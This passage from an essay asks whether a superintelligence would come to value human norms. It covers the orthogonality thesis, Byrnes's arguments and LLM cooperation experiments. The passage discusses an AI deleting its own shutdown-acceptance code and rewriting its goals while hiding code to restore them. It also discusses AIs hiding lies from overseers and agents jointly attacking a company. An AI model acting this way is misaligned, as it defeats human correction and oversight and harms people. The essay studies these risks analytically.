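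The best argument that cosmic norms could protect people is that a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing us. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a host would punish it for taking the Earth's sunlight, which is about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. It should then spare us if the punishment would make it lose more than about 1/2,200 of the Sun's output. But it would also have to consider hosts that might punish it for wasting sunlight on us, or for sparing a species that keeps billions of animals in factory farms. The small sacrifice is a reason to spare us only if the superintelligence thinks a host is more likely to want people protected than gone, and it would have very little evidence either way.

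## Whether a superintelligence would value the norms for their own sake

A superintelligence that valued fair dealing for its own sake would spare people whether or not a cosmic host was watching or a rival might retaliate. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether reasoning alone can lead an agent to endorse a moral norm for its own sake.

### The case that reason leads to morality

Immanuel Kant thought that morality binds every rational being, so on his view it would bind a rational machine too. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard defended a modern version of this idea in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996).

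1. An agent that chooses a goal has to regard it as worth pursuing.
2. Goals get their worth from the agents who choose them for reasons.
3. So an agent has to value its own capacity to choose goals.
4. That capacity is no less valuable in someone else.
5. So the agent has to value other choosers as well, and can't treat them as mere tools.

If this is right, a superintelligence that takes people's land to make paperclips is inconsistent. It is like someone who values copper because it conducts electricity but thinks his neighbour's copper, which conducts just as well, is worthless. Critics mostly attack step 4. A father can value his daughter above all other children without believing she has some quality they lack, and an agent might likewise value its own choices just because they are its own.

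Moral realists, who believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, can reach a similar conclusion by another route.

1. There are moral facts.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, as it would discover mathematical facts.
3. An agent that fully understands a moral fact is motivated to act on it.
4. The moral facts favour dealing fairly with people.

Realists disagree about step 3. Internalists think anyone who sincerely believes stealing is wrong must be at least slightly averse to it. Externalists think a person could believe it and be just as willing to steal as before. Step 4 is also uncertain, because if Street is right that evolution shaped human values without regard to moral truth, the truth might be very different from what people believe.

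### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. The belief that a bridge is about to collapse keeps you off it only if you want to avoid falling. If Hume was right, a superintelligence's beliefs about human moral norms would not move it to follow them unless it also had some desire that following them would satisfy.

1. An agent acts only if it wants something.
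2. Reasoning can correct its beliefs and its choice of means, but can't produce a new final desire from beliefs alone.
3. So an agent can become far more intelligent without coming to want anything new for its own sake.

A superintelligence might start with almost any desire. An essay published by Oxford University Press (2015) describes how one could emerge from programs for fighting wars, exploiting stock markets, winning at chess or empathising with lonely people, and casts doubt on the idea that these would all end up wanting the same things.

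The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It fits well with Hume's view that beliefs alone don't motivate action, but Bostrom argues that it could be true even if Hume were wrong and moral beliefs did motivate. An agent could still want paperclips so strongly that the moral motive never prevailed. It might be superb at planning but never form the moral beliefs. Or it might have no beliefs or desires in the human sense, just a process that reliably finds effective actions.

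Bostrom can allow for all this because he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, since the man could still be brilliant at planning, including at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

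If a Kantian proved that a paperclip maximizer was irrational, Bostrom could accept the proof and still expect the maximizer to take over the world. They mainly need to settle whether an agent could be capable enough to take over without having whatever moral understanding requires.

Some clever people can explain why fraud is wrong and still commit it without a qualm, which is some evidence that understanding a moral norm doesn't guarantee valuing it. An internalist can reply that these people don't fully understand why fraud is wrong, but this is very hard to test if the only proof of full understanding is that the person cares. Chess programs beat every human without any grasp of ethics, although chess doesn't require understanding people.

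A better test would be to build many highly capable systems with different goals, keep human moral writing away from them, and see whether their goals grew more alike as they became more intelligent. This would be extremely dangerous with systems capable enough to settle the question. The results might also be hard to interpret, since agents with different final goals could behave alike because honesty or self-preservation was useful to all of them.

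The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply any particular combination would be easy to build. He suggests that a digital copy of a human brain might keep the person's motives even after being enhanced to superintelligence, though the copying or enhancement could corrupt them. So even if intelligence doesn't guarantee decency, a superintelligence could still be decent because of what its makers built it from.

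### From hexagons to ethics

*The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay posted on LessWrong, rejects any separation between intelligence and good values. Its argument is roughly this.

1. Some arrangements are objectively better than others. Hexagonal cells, for example, divide up an area with less wall than squares or triangles.
2. Intelligence is the ability to recognise such patterns, and the same ability works in geometry, art and ethics.
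3. A system that improves itself has to be able to tell better from worse, so it will not keep a destructive goal.
4. It will see that turning the living Earth into computing material would replace something complex with something crude, and will preserve humanity.

Hexagons use about 7% less material than squares, not 15% less as the essay says, and they are better only for a particular purpose. They suit a bee that needs to save wax, but a gallery owner who wants to hang as many paintings as possible would rather have more wall. An agent could know everything about efficient shapes and use it all to make paperclips. It could also improve itself for thousands of years, keeping each change that led to more paperclips.

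The essay's standard is that valuable things create or sustain complex systems. This standard doesn't obviously protect people. The malaria parasite is complex and precisely adapted to its hosts, but few people would want a superintelligence to stop doctors from killing it. And an agent that valued human complexity might be satisfied with preserving a few thousand people.

One reader suggested that the essay might be relying on the fact that cooperation works. The reader then answered that it works for humans because they are all limited to a similar level of effectiveness, whereas an AI that could multiply itself and build robots for its projects might find cooperation more trouble than it was worth. The appeal to objective value therefore does not advance the argument.

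Intelligence can still improve an agent's values, because more knowledge and better reasoning can extend a concern the agent already has. Someone who thinks suffering matters, and then learns that lobsters can suffer, has a reason to stop boiling them alive. A paperclip maximizer, which has no concern for suffering, could learn the same fact and be unmoved.

### Why people take pride in following rules

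Most people care about moral norms, but rarely because an argument persuaded them to. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes mental mechanisms by which people learn the rules around them, follow those rules, and punish anyone who breaks them.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safer, attributes much of this to what he calls approval reward. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025) compares the brain to a reinforcement learning system, which learns to do whatever earns it a reward signal. Eating when you are hungry is rewarding, and pain is the opposite. Byrnes thinks other people's reactions have a similar effect. If Zoe is watching you and seems pleased, you feel good. You then come to feel good even when Zoe is absent and you only imagine her approval. As a result,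 people take pride in following norms when they are alone, and often want to punish those who don't.

An engineer couldn't get the same result just by rewarding a robot each time she noticed it following a rule. According to Byrnes, the robot would learn to want her to notice it following rules, and would break them when she wasn't looking. Approval reward avoids this because it responds to a person's thoughts and plans as well as their conduct, and people can't hide their intentions from their own brains.

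This account also explains what happens when people reflect. Someone may crave a cigarette and wish they didn't. Byrnes thinks that both the craving and the wish come from the brain's reward system, whereas Kant might have attributed the craving to the body and the wish to reason. On Byrnes's view, the desires people endorse are roughly the ones that would impress their friends and heroes. An agent without approval reward would have little reason to reject its existing desires. Reflection would make it better at pursuing its goals but would hardly change them. If it wanted to cure cancer, for example, it would want to keep wanting that, because the desire makes a cure more likely.

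Byrnes's theory, if correct, is a serious problem for anyone who expects a superintelligence to reason its way to endorsing human norms. But the theory is still speculative, because it relies on groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, that he infers exist but does not claim to have observed.

Approval reward also doesn't favour fair norms, because it makes people proud of whatever the people they admire approve of, which once included binding their daughters' feet. An AI with this drive might care most about the approval of other AIs. One reader of Byrnes's essay reports that he was selfless to a fault until he replaced the person whose approval he imagined with a fictional character he chose. He then began to feel proud of acts that benefited himself. This is one person's account of his own mind, but an AI that can edit itself could presumably make such a change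 far more thoroughly.

Norms also need people willing to enforce them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 3 for defecting was enough to make cooperation the better choice. Suppose that an onlooker who imposes the penalty loses 1 and gains nothing. If she is purely selfish, she will leave the job to someone else, and so will everyone like her. If she would be ashamed to let a cheat get away with it, she may accept the loss.

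Byrnes guesses that about 99% of people want to follow and enforce norms for their own sake, which leaves enough honest judges and police officers to deal with the other 1%. He expects the figure for future AIs to be 0% unless someone works out how to change it. Every institution would then have to withstand cheating by its own enforcers, and he thinks humans have no hope of designing such institutions. He thinks superintelligences might solve this problem among themselves, perhaps by merging into one.

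### Whether an AI could inherit human norms

Whether a superintelligence has anything like approval reward will depend on how people build it. Large language models learn mainly by imitating human writing, so they also imitate people who care what others think of them. A system that learned by reinforcement alone would have no such drive unless its programmers added one, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do that. He thinks approval reward doesn't fit the simplest theoretical model of an agent, which maximizes some quantity.

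In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes expects that a superintelligence would not value the norms for their own sake. An AI that could found companies or invent new sciences would have to find actions that almost nobody would hit on by chance. The only two working methods he knows of are imitating skilled humans and searching for whatever actions would bring about the outcome the AI wants. He argues that searching makes an AI ruthless by default, because it will use any means that works. For such an AI, "it is bad to lie" becomes "it is bad to get caught lying", and if it wants someone to be happy, it may drug them.

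Imitation doesn't have this problem, since most of the people the AI imitates aren't ruthless. But Byrnes argues that a superintelligence descended from language models still wouldn't keep the norms in human writing. He imagines putting millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world to explore, and opening it after thousands of years. People who started with stone tools eventually invented writing, algebra and computers with no outside help. To do something comparable, the models would have to keep learning, and they would need a way to select which of their new ideas to keep. He thinks the selection would have to depend on which ideas worked, or errors would pile up. Over the centuries, what the models had learned from people would become a smaller and smaller part of what they knew, until almost everything about them came from the search for what worked and they were ruthless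 too.

Several readers objected. One pointed out that the AI could keep receiving training in good character while it learned. Suppose the models begin with 100 units of training on human writing and add 100 units of new learning every century. After 99 centuries, the human writing makes up only 1% of the total. But if a tenth of each century's new learning is training in good character, such training stays at about a tenth of the total however long the box remains shut. The reader also suggested that an AI might interpret new experiences in light of its existing values, as people do, and so reinforce those values.

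Another reader observed that people also made their discoveries by searching for what worked, yet most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees and credits their social instincts. A scientist's social instincts are largely inborn, and studying physics won't overwrite them. A language model, however, stores its values and its knowledge in the same adjustable numbers, so new learning could change both. The readers' proposal would give the model something closer to a permanent conscience, but no one knows whether a tenth of its training, or any other share, would be enough.

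Byrnes makes a good case that a superintelligence wouldn't come to care about human norms on its own. His case that it would lose norms it already had is weaker, because it depends on imitation and ruthless search being the only ways to become highly capable. People learn a great deal just by noticing that something has surprised them, which doesn't seem to be imitation or ruthless search.

### Changing goals to get a better deal

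An agent normally has good reason to keep its final goals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that it might still change them, but only if it expects the change to serve its old goals better. This is likely only if the agent cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly see its goals.

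One illustration is an AI that wants only paperclips and has programmers who may switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its goals to give half the weight to paperclips and half to what the programmers want. Suppose it has a 10% chance of surviving unchanged and would then make 100 tonnes of paperclips, for an expected 10 tonnes. If it changes, it has a 90% chance of surviving and would then make 50 tonnes, for an expected 45. Later it extends its concern to all of humanity for much the same reason, so by the time it is strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

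Suppose someone blackmails an AI by demanding 20 units of its resources and threatening to kill people it cares about, which it would consider as bad as losing 30 units. The AI would do better to give in. But suppose that, before anyone threatened it, the AI had publicly changed its goals so that it considers giving in to blackmail as bad in itself as losing 50 units. Giving in would then be as bad as losing 70 units in all, and refusing would be as bad as losing 30, so it would refuse. A blackmailer who can see this has nothing to gain from making the threat, so the AI keeps its 20 units and does better even by its old goals.

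An AI that changed itself in this way would have come to value standing firm for its own sake, although it began with a purely selfish calculation. Prudence could lead an agent to endorse keeping promises by the same process, but it could also lead an agent to endorse much worse things. A blackmailer could rewrite its goals so that it wanted to carry out its threats. An agent dividing $100 with someone else could make itself hate any share below $80, and the other might give in. If both did this, they would get nothing. Blackmail is also hard to define precisely enough to build a hatred of it into an agent, because a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 is also withholding something to get what she wants.

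An agent also wouldn't always want to make itself honest. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if they can't tell. An AI that couldn't lie would announce that its castle was strong whenever it was, so its silence would reveal that the castle was weak. If the AI loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, an honest AI loses 5 on average, while an AI that everybody knows might lie loses only 2.

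Miller and colleagues argue that self-modification challenges a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal in every environment. Among watchful rivals, a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer might soon change its own goal to win their trust. They accept a weaker version, which holds that each combination is possible in at least some environment. An AI that quickly became far stronger than everyone else would be in such an environment, because it wouldn't need anyone to trust it.

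People could therefore bargain over an AI's goals only while the AI was weak enough to need their help. The town with the power station might insist that the AI change its goals before it finished building its machines, but checking whether it had done so could be as hard as checking whether it would keep a promise. The AI could even make the change sincerely after hiding code that would later restore its old goals.

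A superintelligence that sincerely came to care about people through one bargain could lose that concern through another. Imagine that a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. They then meet a more dangerous agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they come to share its tastes. Both agree, because peace would allow so many more thumbtacks. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it agreed to every step. A superintelligence could guard against this by refusing any change that its original self would have regretted, but that might not preserve its concern for people, because its original self might not have cared about them at all.

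### Discarding norms and revising them

A superintelligence might reject human norms because it had no use for them, or because it shared some of the concerns behind them and concluded that the norms were parochial or unjust. These two kinds of rejection would look very different to the people affected.

Wood imagines an anthropologist, Eve, who lives among a remote people, the Humanos. They sacrifice several children every spring, and one year they tell her that her own son must be among them. Their wisest elders consider this a sacred duty. Eve concludes that their customs may have served them well for centuries but have no authority over her, and she may call the police. She rejects the custom because she cares about children, not because she has given up on morality.

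Wood then describes a superintelligence called Asimov that studies humanity in much the same spirit. It notices that people value honesty except for white lies, respect conscious life except for the animals they eat, and oppose violence except in just wars. They are also about to switch Asimov off, which their rules of AI ethics allow. Asimov finds an instruction in its own code to accept this, decides the instruction is barbaric, and deletes it.

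Asimov's indignation resembles Eve's, but Wood also gives Asimov reasons that have nothing to do with justice. People might build a rival to it, and computers run better in the cold than in a climate that suits humans. An AI that acted on these reasons would be discarding the norms. People might find it hard to tell which kind of reason an AI had acted on, particularly if it was good at moral argument.

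If the AI with the power station discarded the norm of keeping promises, it would cut off power to the whole town. If it revised the norm, it might keep supplying the homes and the hospital but refuse to power the slaughterhouse. Many of the townspeople would be furious, though some philosophers would say the AI had understood morality better than the townspeople had.

The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold think we should want machines with higher moral standards than ours, because humans treat one another and other animals so badly. But they worry about living under such machines, which might take away our freedom to favour our own group, for instance. Losing a freedom can be progress, as when people lost the freedom to own slaves or put children to work in factories. But machines might restrict us so skilfully that we didn't notice, and we would then be living in what Price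 and Vold call a "well-curated moral zoo".

Higher moral standards could also make a superintelligence less willing to compromise. People who regard a practice as an atrocity don't usually agree to allow some of it. A superintelligence that was sure it had found the moral truth might see no reason to negotiate with us about farm animals. In an extreme case, it might decide that it could create beings happier and kinder than humans, and that justice required replacing us with them.

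Bentham's Bulldog is much more optimistic about revision, and worries more that AIs will preserve the moral mistakes of the twenty-first century. The essay proposes that, if there are no moral facts, AIs should compromise among the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of them would want to maximize total wellbeing, that view would get half the votes in an imaginary parliament. This keeps a norm of compromise central to the AI's decisions, but all the votes belong to humans, and an AI would have no reason to count them unless it already cared what humans think.

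### Whether reflection would bring moral views together

People would have less to fear from revision if careful reflection led everyone, including AIs, to much the same morality. Forethought concludes that, even with superintelligent advisers, most people with power probably wouldn't both come to agree on the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

People's agreement about what is valuable may hide deeper differences. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want will both support a new hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for a state of uninterrupted bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second might see little value in such a life.

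People also have reasons to fit in with their neighbours. The Mormon church once endorsed polygamy, but after years of pressure from the United States government, its president announced in 1890 that God had revealed that polygamy should stop. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. Such agreement need not come from better moral reasoning. A superintelligence too strong for anyone to pressure would lack even this reason to agree.

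Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot can't be more than twenty metres apart after walking ten metres each, but they could be two hundred miles apart after walking a hundred miles each. Humans have done very little moral reflection so far, so the present closeness of their views doesn't show that further reflection would keep them close. But the comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards a common destination, and moral realists think that moral truth might.

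The spread of democracy and the abolition of slavery might suggest that societies tend to move towards better values. Forethought replies that we would naturally see history as progress towards our values, since history gave us those values. Much of the progress also happened because mistreated people organised and protested. Chickens can't do this, and engineers could design digital minds that never complained.

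Its main argument considers what would happen if moral realism were true and if it were false.

If moral realism is true, the correct morality would probably strike most people as strange, so they might learn what it was and not care. If moral beliefs always motivate, people might prefer not to learn it, just as someone might avoid a lecture on how much he ought to give to charity. A superintelligence could have an even stronger reason to avoid learning it. If it wanted to go on making paperclips, and knew that understanding ethics would make it want something else, it would have to avoid studying ethics too closely to protect its goal. The realist argument assumes that an intelligent agent would discover the moral facts, but a sufficiently intelligent agent might predict how they would change its goals and choose not to learn them.

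Suppose there are no moral facts independent of what anyone wants. People reflecting on their values would then have nothing outside their own attitudes to converge on, and they would start with different intuitions and different ideas about how to reflect. Even two people who agreed that only happiness mattered would have to decide which experiences were best and what kinds of brain or computer produced them most efficiently. Forethought sees no reason why they would reach the same answers.

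This is a strong argument against expecting everyone to agree on the best possible future, but people could be safe from a superintelligence with far less agreement than that. Forethought imagines two moral views that rank possible improvements to the world. Both might put curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty first, and disagree only much further down the list. They could also share a rule against taking people's land. They overlap because both start from concern for people. A superintelligence that learned its values from human writing might start from the same concern and disagree with us mainly about the later items. One that started out valuing only paperclips could fail to value curing malaria however long it reflected, unless moral realists are right that reason alone would lead it to.

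## What the conduct of present AI systems shows

Large language models, which learn from human writing, are the nearest thing we have to an AI that starts from human concerns. Researchers have tested them in many of the games economists use to study human cooperation. None of them is a superintelligence, but newer models are far more capable than older ones, so the games offer some evidence on whether cooperation rises or falls as AI becomes more capable.

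### Models that reason before they answer

Some models answer immediately, while reasoning models first work through the problem. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares the two kinds in four model families. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and can keep them or give them to the other player, who receives double. If both give, both end with 200, but a player who keeps while the other gives ends with 300. In its public-goods game, four players can each put 100 points into a pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. A contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, but if everyone contributes, everyone ends with 200.

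The models played 100 single-round trials of each game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model cooperated, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public-goods game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |
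| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |

GPT-4o and o1 may differ in ways besides reasoning. But Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in 15 steps before choosing in the public-goods game, and its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. This is good evidence that reasoning can reduce cooperation, though Claude's small drop suggests that it doesn't necessarily do so.

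In a single round, keeping the points earns a player more whatever the others do, which may explain the reasoning models' choices. Their conduct is harder to excuse in games of ten rounds between groups of four, where all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but groups with more o1 players earned less.

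Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar difference in a game with penalties. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, usually in five runs. Each player received 20 tokens a round and could contribute some of them to a common fund, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. Players could join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Four models without reasoning contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, while five versions of reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6. People in an earlier experiment contributed 18.3. But one reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more when the researchers set it to reason for longer (9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens), although the last figure comes from a single run.

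The people also punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Human norms depend partly on people who punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off, and these models mostly didn't do that.

### When cooperation pays

Later experiments suggest that whether a model reasons before answering only partly explains whether it cooperates. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas, and ran each combination of players three times. In single rounds, the five newer models nearly always defected, including two that didn't use extended reasoning. The oldest model, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

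The researchers then changed the games in four ways so that players could gain by cooperating. In the first version, players met the same partner repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time, which was high enough to meet the condition for cooperation in repeated games. In the second, players met new partners and saw those partners' records. In the third, players could hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knew. In the fourth, they could agree on binding payments that depended on what each player did. In the table, 0% means that players earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% means that they earned what they would if everyone cooperated.

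| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Single round, nothing added | 7% |
| New partners, with detailed records | 23% |
| New partners, with simple records | 32% |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Binding contract | 80% |

In a simulation where the more successful models gradually replaced the others, the gain rose to about 99% or more with repetition, mediators or contracts. Without any of these, it fell to 2%. In most of their written reasons for cooperating, the models appealed at least partly to self-interest. These results support premise 4, that capable agents use the solutions that work, but they are evidence that the models complied with a norm, not that they adopted or endorsed it.

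The clearest evidence that greater capability favours cooperation comes from *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Three recent reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners, with ten runs for each of 18 combinations of strategy, reputation and facial expression. The models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with partners that tried to exploit them. Three older models cooperated with generous partners 74.4% of the time. *SODE* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models cooperated more with generous partners than with exploitative ones, but that they often calculated the payoff from a single turn and defected when they would have done better to think further ahead.

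De Melo and colleagues also tried a game in which each player does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. The newer models always cooperated, but the older ones cooperated only about 60% of the time. So the older models' choices, cooperative or not, may sometimes have reflected confusion more than any attitude toward their partners.

*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) suggests that these results are mixed because better reasoning moves models towards whatever a game rewards. If so, models that reason better should defect more in games that reward defection and cooperate more in games that reward cooperation, which fits most of the experiments so far. This would be bad for people who had nothing to offer a superintelligence, because sparing them would be like cooperating in a single-round game, where cooperation brings no later benefit.

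### The last round, and who made the model

The last round of a game with a known end is a better test of whether a model has gone beyond compliance, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. De Melo and colleagues found that, against generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated when its partner had a good reputation, but not always when the reputation was bad.

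In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found a similar split. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth and last round, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from above 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that it may just not have applied the reasoning that favors defecting at the end. Even if Claude has adopted a policy of cooperating, a ten-round game can't show whether it would keep that policy after long reflection.

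Overall cooperation rates ran from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. They changed in opposite directions at different companies:

- Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano.
- Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or ability to reason did. If this is right, how cooperative a model is depends more on how its makers train it than on how capable it is. That gives some hope that people can build a decent superintelligence, but also reason to doubt that intelligence alone would make it decent.

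The individual figures are less reliable. The nine most advanced models played only scripted opponents, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The other 16 also played one another, and had five trials per combination. Comparisons between large and small models therefore partly reflect differences in their opponents. The trial counts for the two parts of the study also don't add up to the reported total of 51,906.

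Moral reasoning doesn't seem to follow general capability closely either. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), experts in moral philosophy listed points that good reasoning about particular dilemmas should include or avoid. A separate model then checked the written reasoning of 14 models against these lists. The 14 models' scores barely correlated with their results in mathematics, programming or general knowledge. In 150 of the dilemmas, the models had to reason according to a named theory. They averaged 65.9% for Kant's ethics and 56.7% for Gauthier's contractarianism. Individual models' scores for Gauthier's theory ranged from 27.3% to 72.2%.

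The researchers suggest that the models' training data may include more about Kant, or that their training may favour his approach. In any case, the test measures how well a model can argue from a theory. A model could get a perfect score on Gauthier without accepting his theory, and might still break every agreement it made.

### Sharing a fishery

Several experiments use GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource such as a lake full of fish. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish. In each of up to 12 rounds, every player decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 units. If fewer than 5 units remain, the stock collapses. Five players can each take 10 units from a full lake every round, but if each takes 20, no fish are left.

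Few models kept the resource from running out. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, which more capable models might correct. Yet *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even though they would have lost nothing by doing so.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents could make their own rules for the fishery, fine those who caught too much, and expel members. When fish were plentiful, all five survived 22.5 percentage points more often under self-government. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, this advantage disappeared, although longer reasoning partly made up for the loss. Hume also expected the rules of justice to fail in such scarcity, for example after a shipwreck.

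### Contracts between unequal players

None of these results is much evidence of what a stronger party would offer a weaker one. The most relevant experiment is in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of a model cross a small board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One has mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left. On 40 of the 80 boards, one player can reach the goal alone while the other needs its help.

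Six models played each board, mostly once under each set of rules. At first, players could only promise to pay for some of each other's moves, and they failed to keep 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The failure rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. The researchers then let players negotiate a contract before moving. A separate model turned the agreed terms into code that transferred the chips automatically. Average joint earnings rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

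On the unequal boards, these contracts raised the weaker player's earnings by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. In 49% of cases, both players agreed to pay for the same number of squares, even though one of them needed the deal far more. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger players may have accepted this because they failed to see how to get better terms, rather than out of generosity. A superintelligence would be much less likely to miss better terms.

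The results were less equal when players bargained over the points they would get for finishing. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player was to receive points from the other. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average, perhaps because points are easier to bargain over than routes across a board. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time with no contract, 79% with a contract written in code, and only 46% with one written in ordinary language.

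### Cooperation at other people's expense

In all these games, cooperation benefits the players and cannot harm anyone else. Outside the laboratory, cooperation can be harmful. Affonso cites pricing programs that learned to keep prices high together without being told to, which benefits the sellers and harms their customers. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of AI agents had worked together in an attack on an outside company. Agents can evidently cooperate without showing the consideration for outsiders that premise 5 requires.

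### What the games leave out

The models were trained on text about these games. Several of the explanations that de Melo and colleagues collected mention tit for tat by name, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is so common in their training data. A model might therefore follow a textbook strategy in a familiar game but behave differently in an unfamiliar situation.

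Small changes to a game can also affect cooperation more than they should. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the best strategy unchanged, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that this scaling changed how often models cooperated. Cooperation also varies between studies and games. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas but only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's games. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas but gave away more than 14 of its 20 tokens in the game with penalties. Because the rates vary this much, they are weak evidence that a model has a settled character.

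The stakes are also nominal. A model that gives up 100 points loses nothing it can use, so being generous is a smaller sacrifice for it than for a person. Developers also train models to be helpful, and many researchers think this training makes the models more cooperative. *Same Method, Different Task* reports, however, that the tendency to cooperate in Llama-3-8B, an open model, was stronger before that training than after it, so the model may have picked it up from human writing.

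No player in these experiments could overpower the others, which is the most serious limitation for the argument about superintelligence. The stronger player on Wyse and colleagues' boards could manage without its partner, but it couldn't seize its partner's chips. Present models also depend on people for electricity, computers and repairs, so even a model that cooperated in every game researchers devised would have done so while it still needed us.

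## Whether the argument is wishful thinking

Critics often accuse people who expect a superintelligence to keep human norms of wishful thinking, which means believing something because it is welcome rather than because of the evidence. Believing for that reason is a fault in the believer, but it doesn't show that any of the five premises is false. A patient who badly wants her scan to be clear may be right that it is, and she can find out by looking at the scan.

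The charge of wishful thinking does matter to anyone who relies on other people's opinions. If someone would be 90% likely to believe in a kindly superintelligence whether the premises were true or false, his belief is no evidence either way. People also tend to stop looking for objections once they have an argument they like, so a welcome argument needs a more careful search for objections than an unwelcome one.

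When critics call the argument wishful thinking, they often mean something stronger, perhaps that it projects human psychology onto an alien mind or that it generalizes from conditions that would no longer hold. Either would be a fault in the argument itself, even if the person making it dreaded the conclusion. An argument can have one fault without the other. A human king with an invincible army has a human mind, so predicting his conduct from human nature isn't projection, but norms that worked among equals may not restrain him. If aliens were no stronger than us and needed our trade, the old conditions would still hold, but assuming that they felt shame would be projection.

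### What biologists expected of predators

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, illustrates projection with a mistake from biology. According to his related essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Vero Wynne-Edwards and several other biologists before 1966 believed that predators would limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Michael J. Wade later bred flour beetles in a laboratory, repeatedly selecting groups with few adults. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to limit their breeding. Cannibalism also keeps numbers down, but it hadn't occurred to the biologists because they had looked for a solution that seemed good to them.

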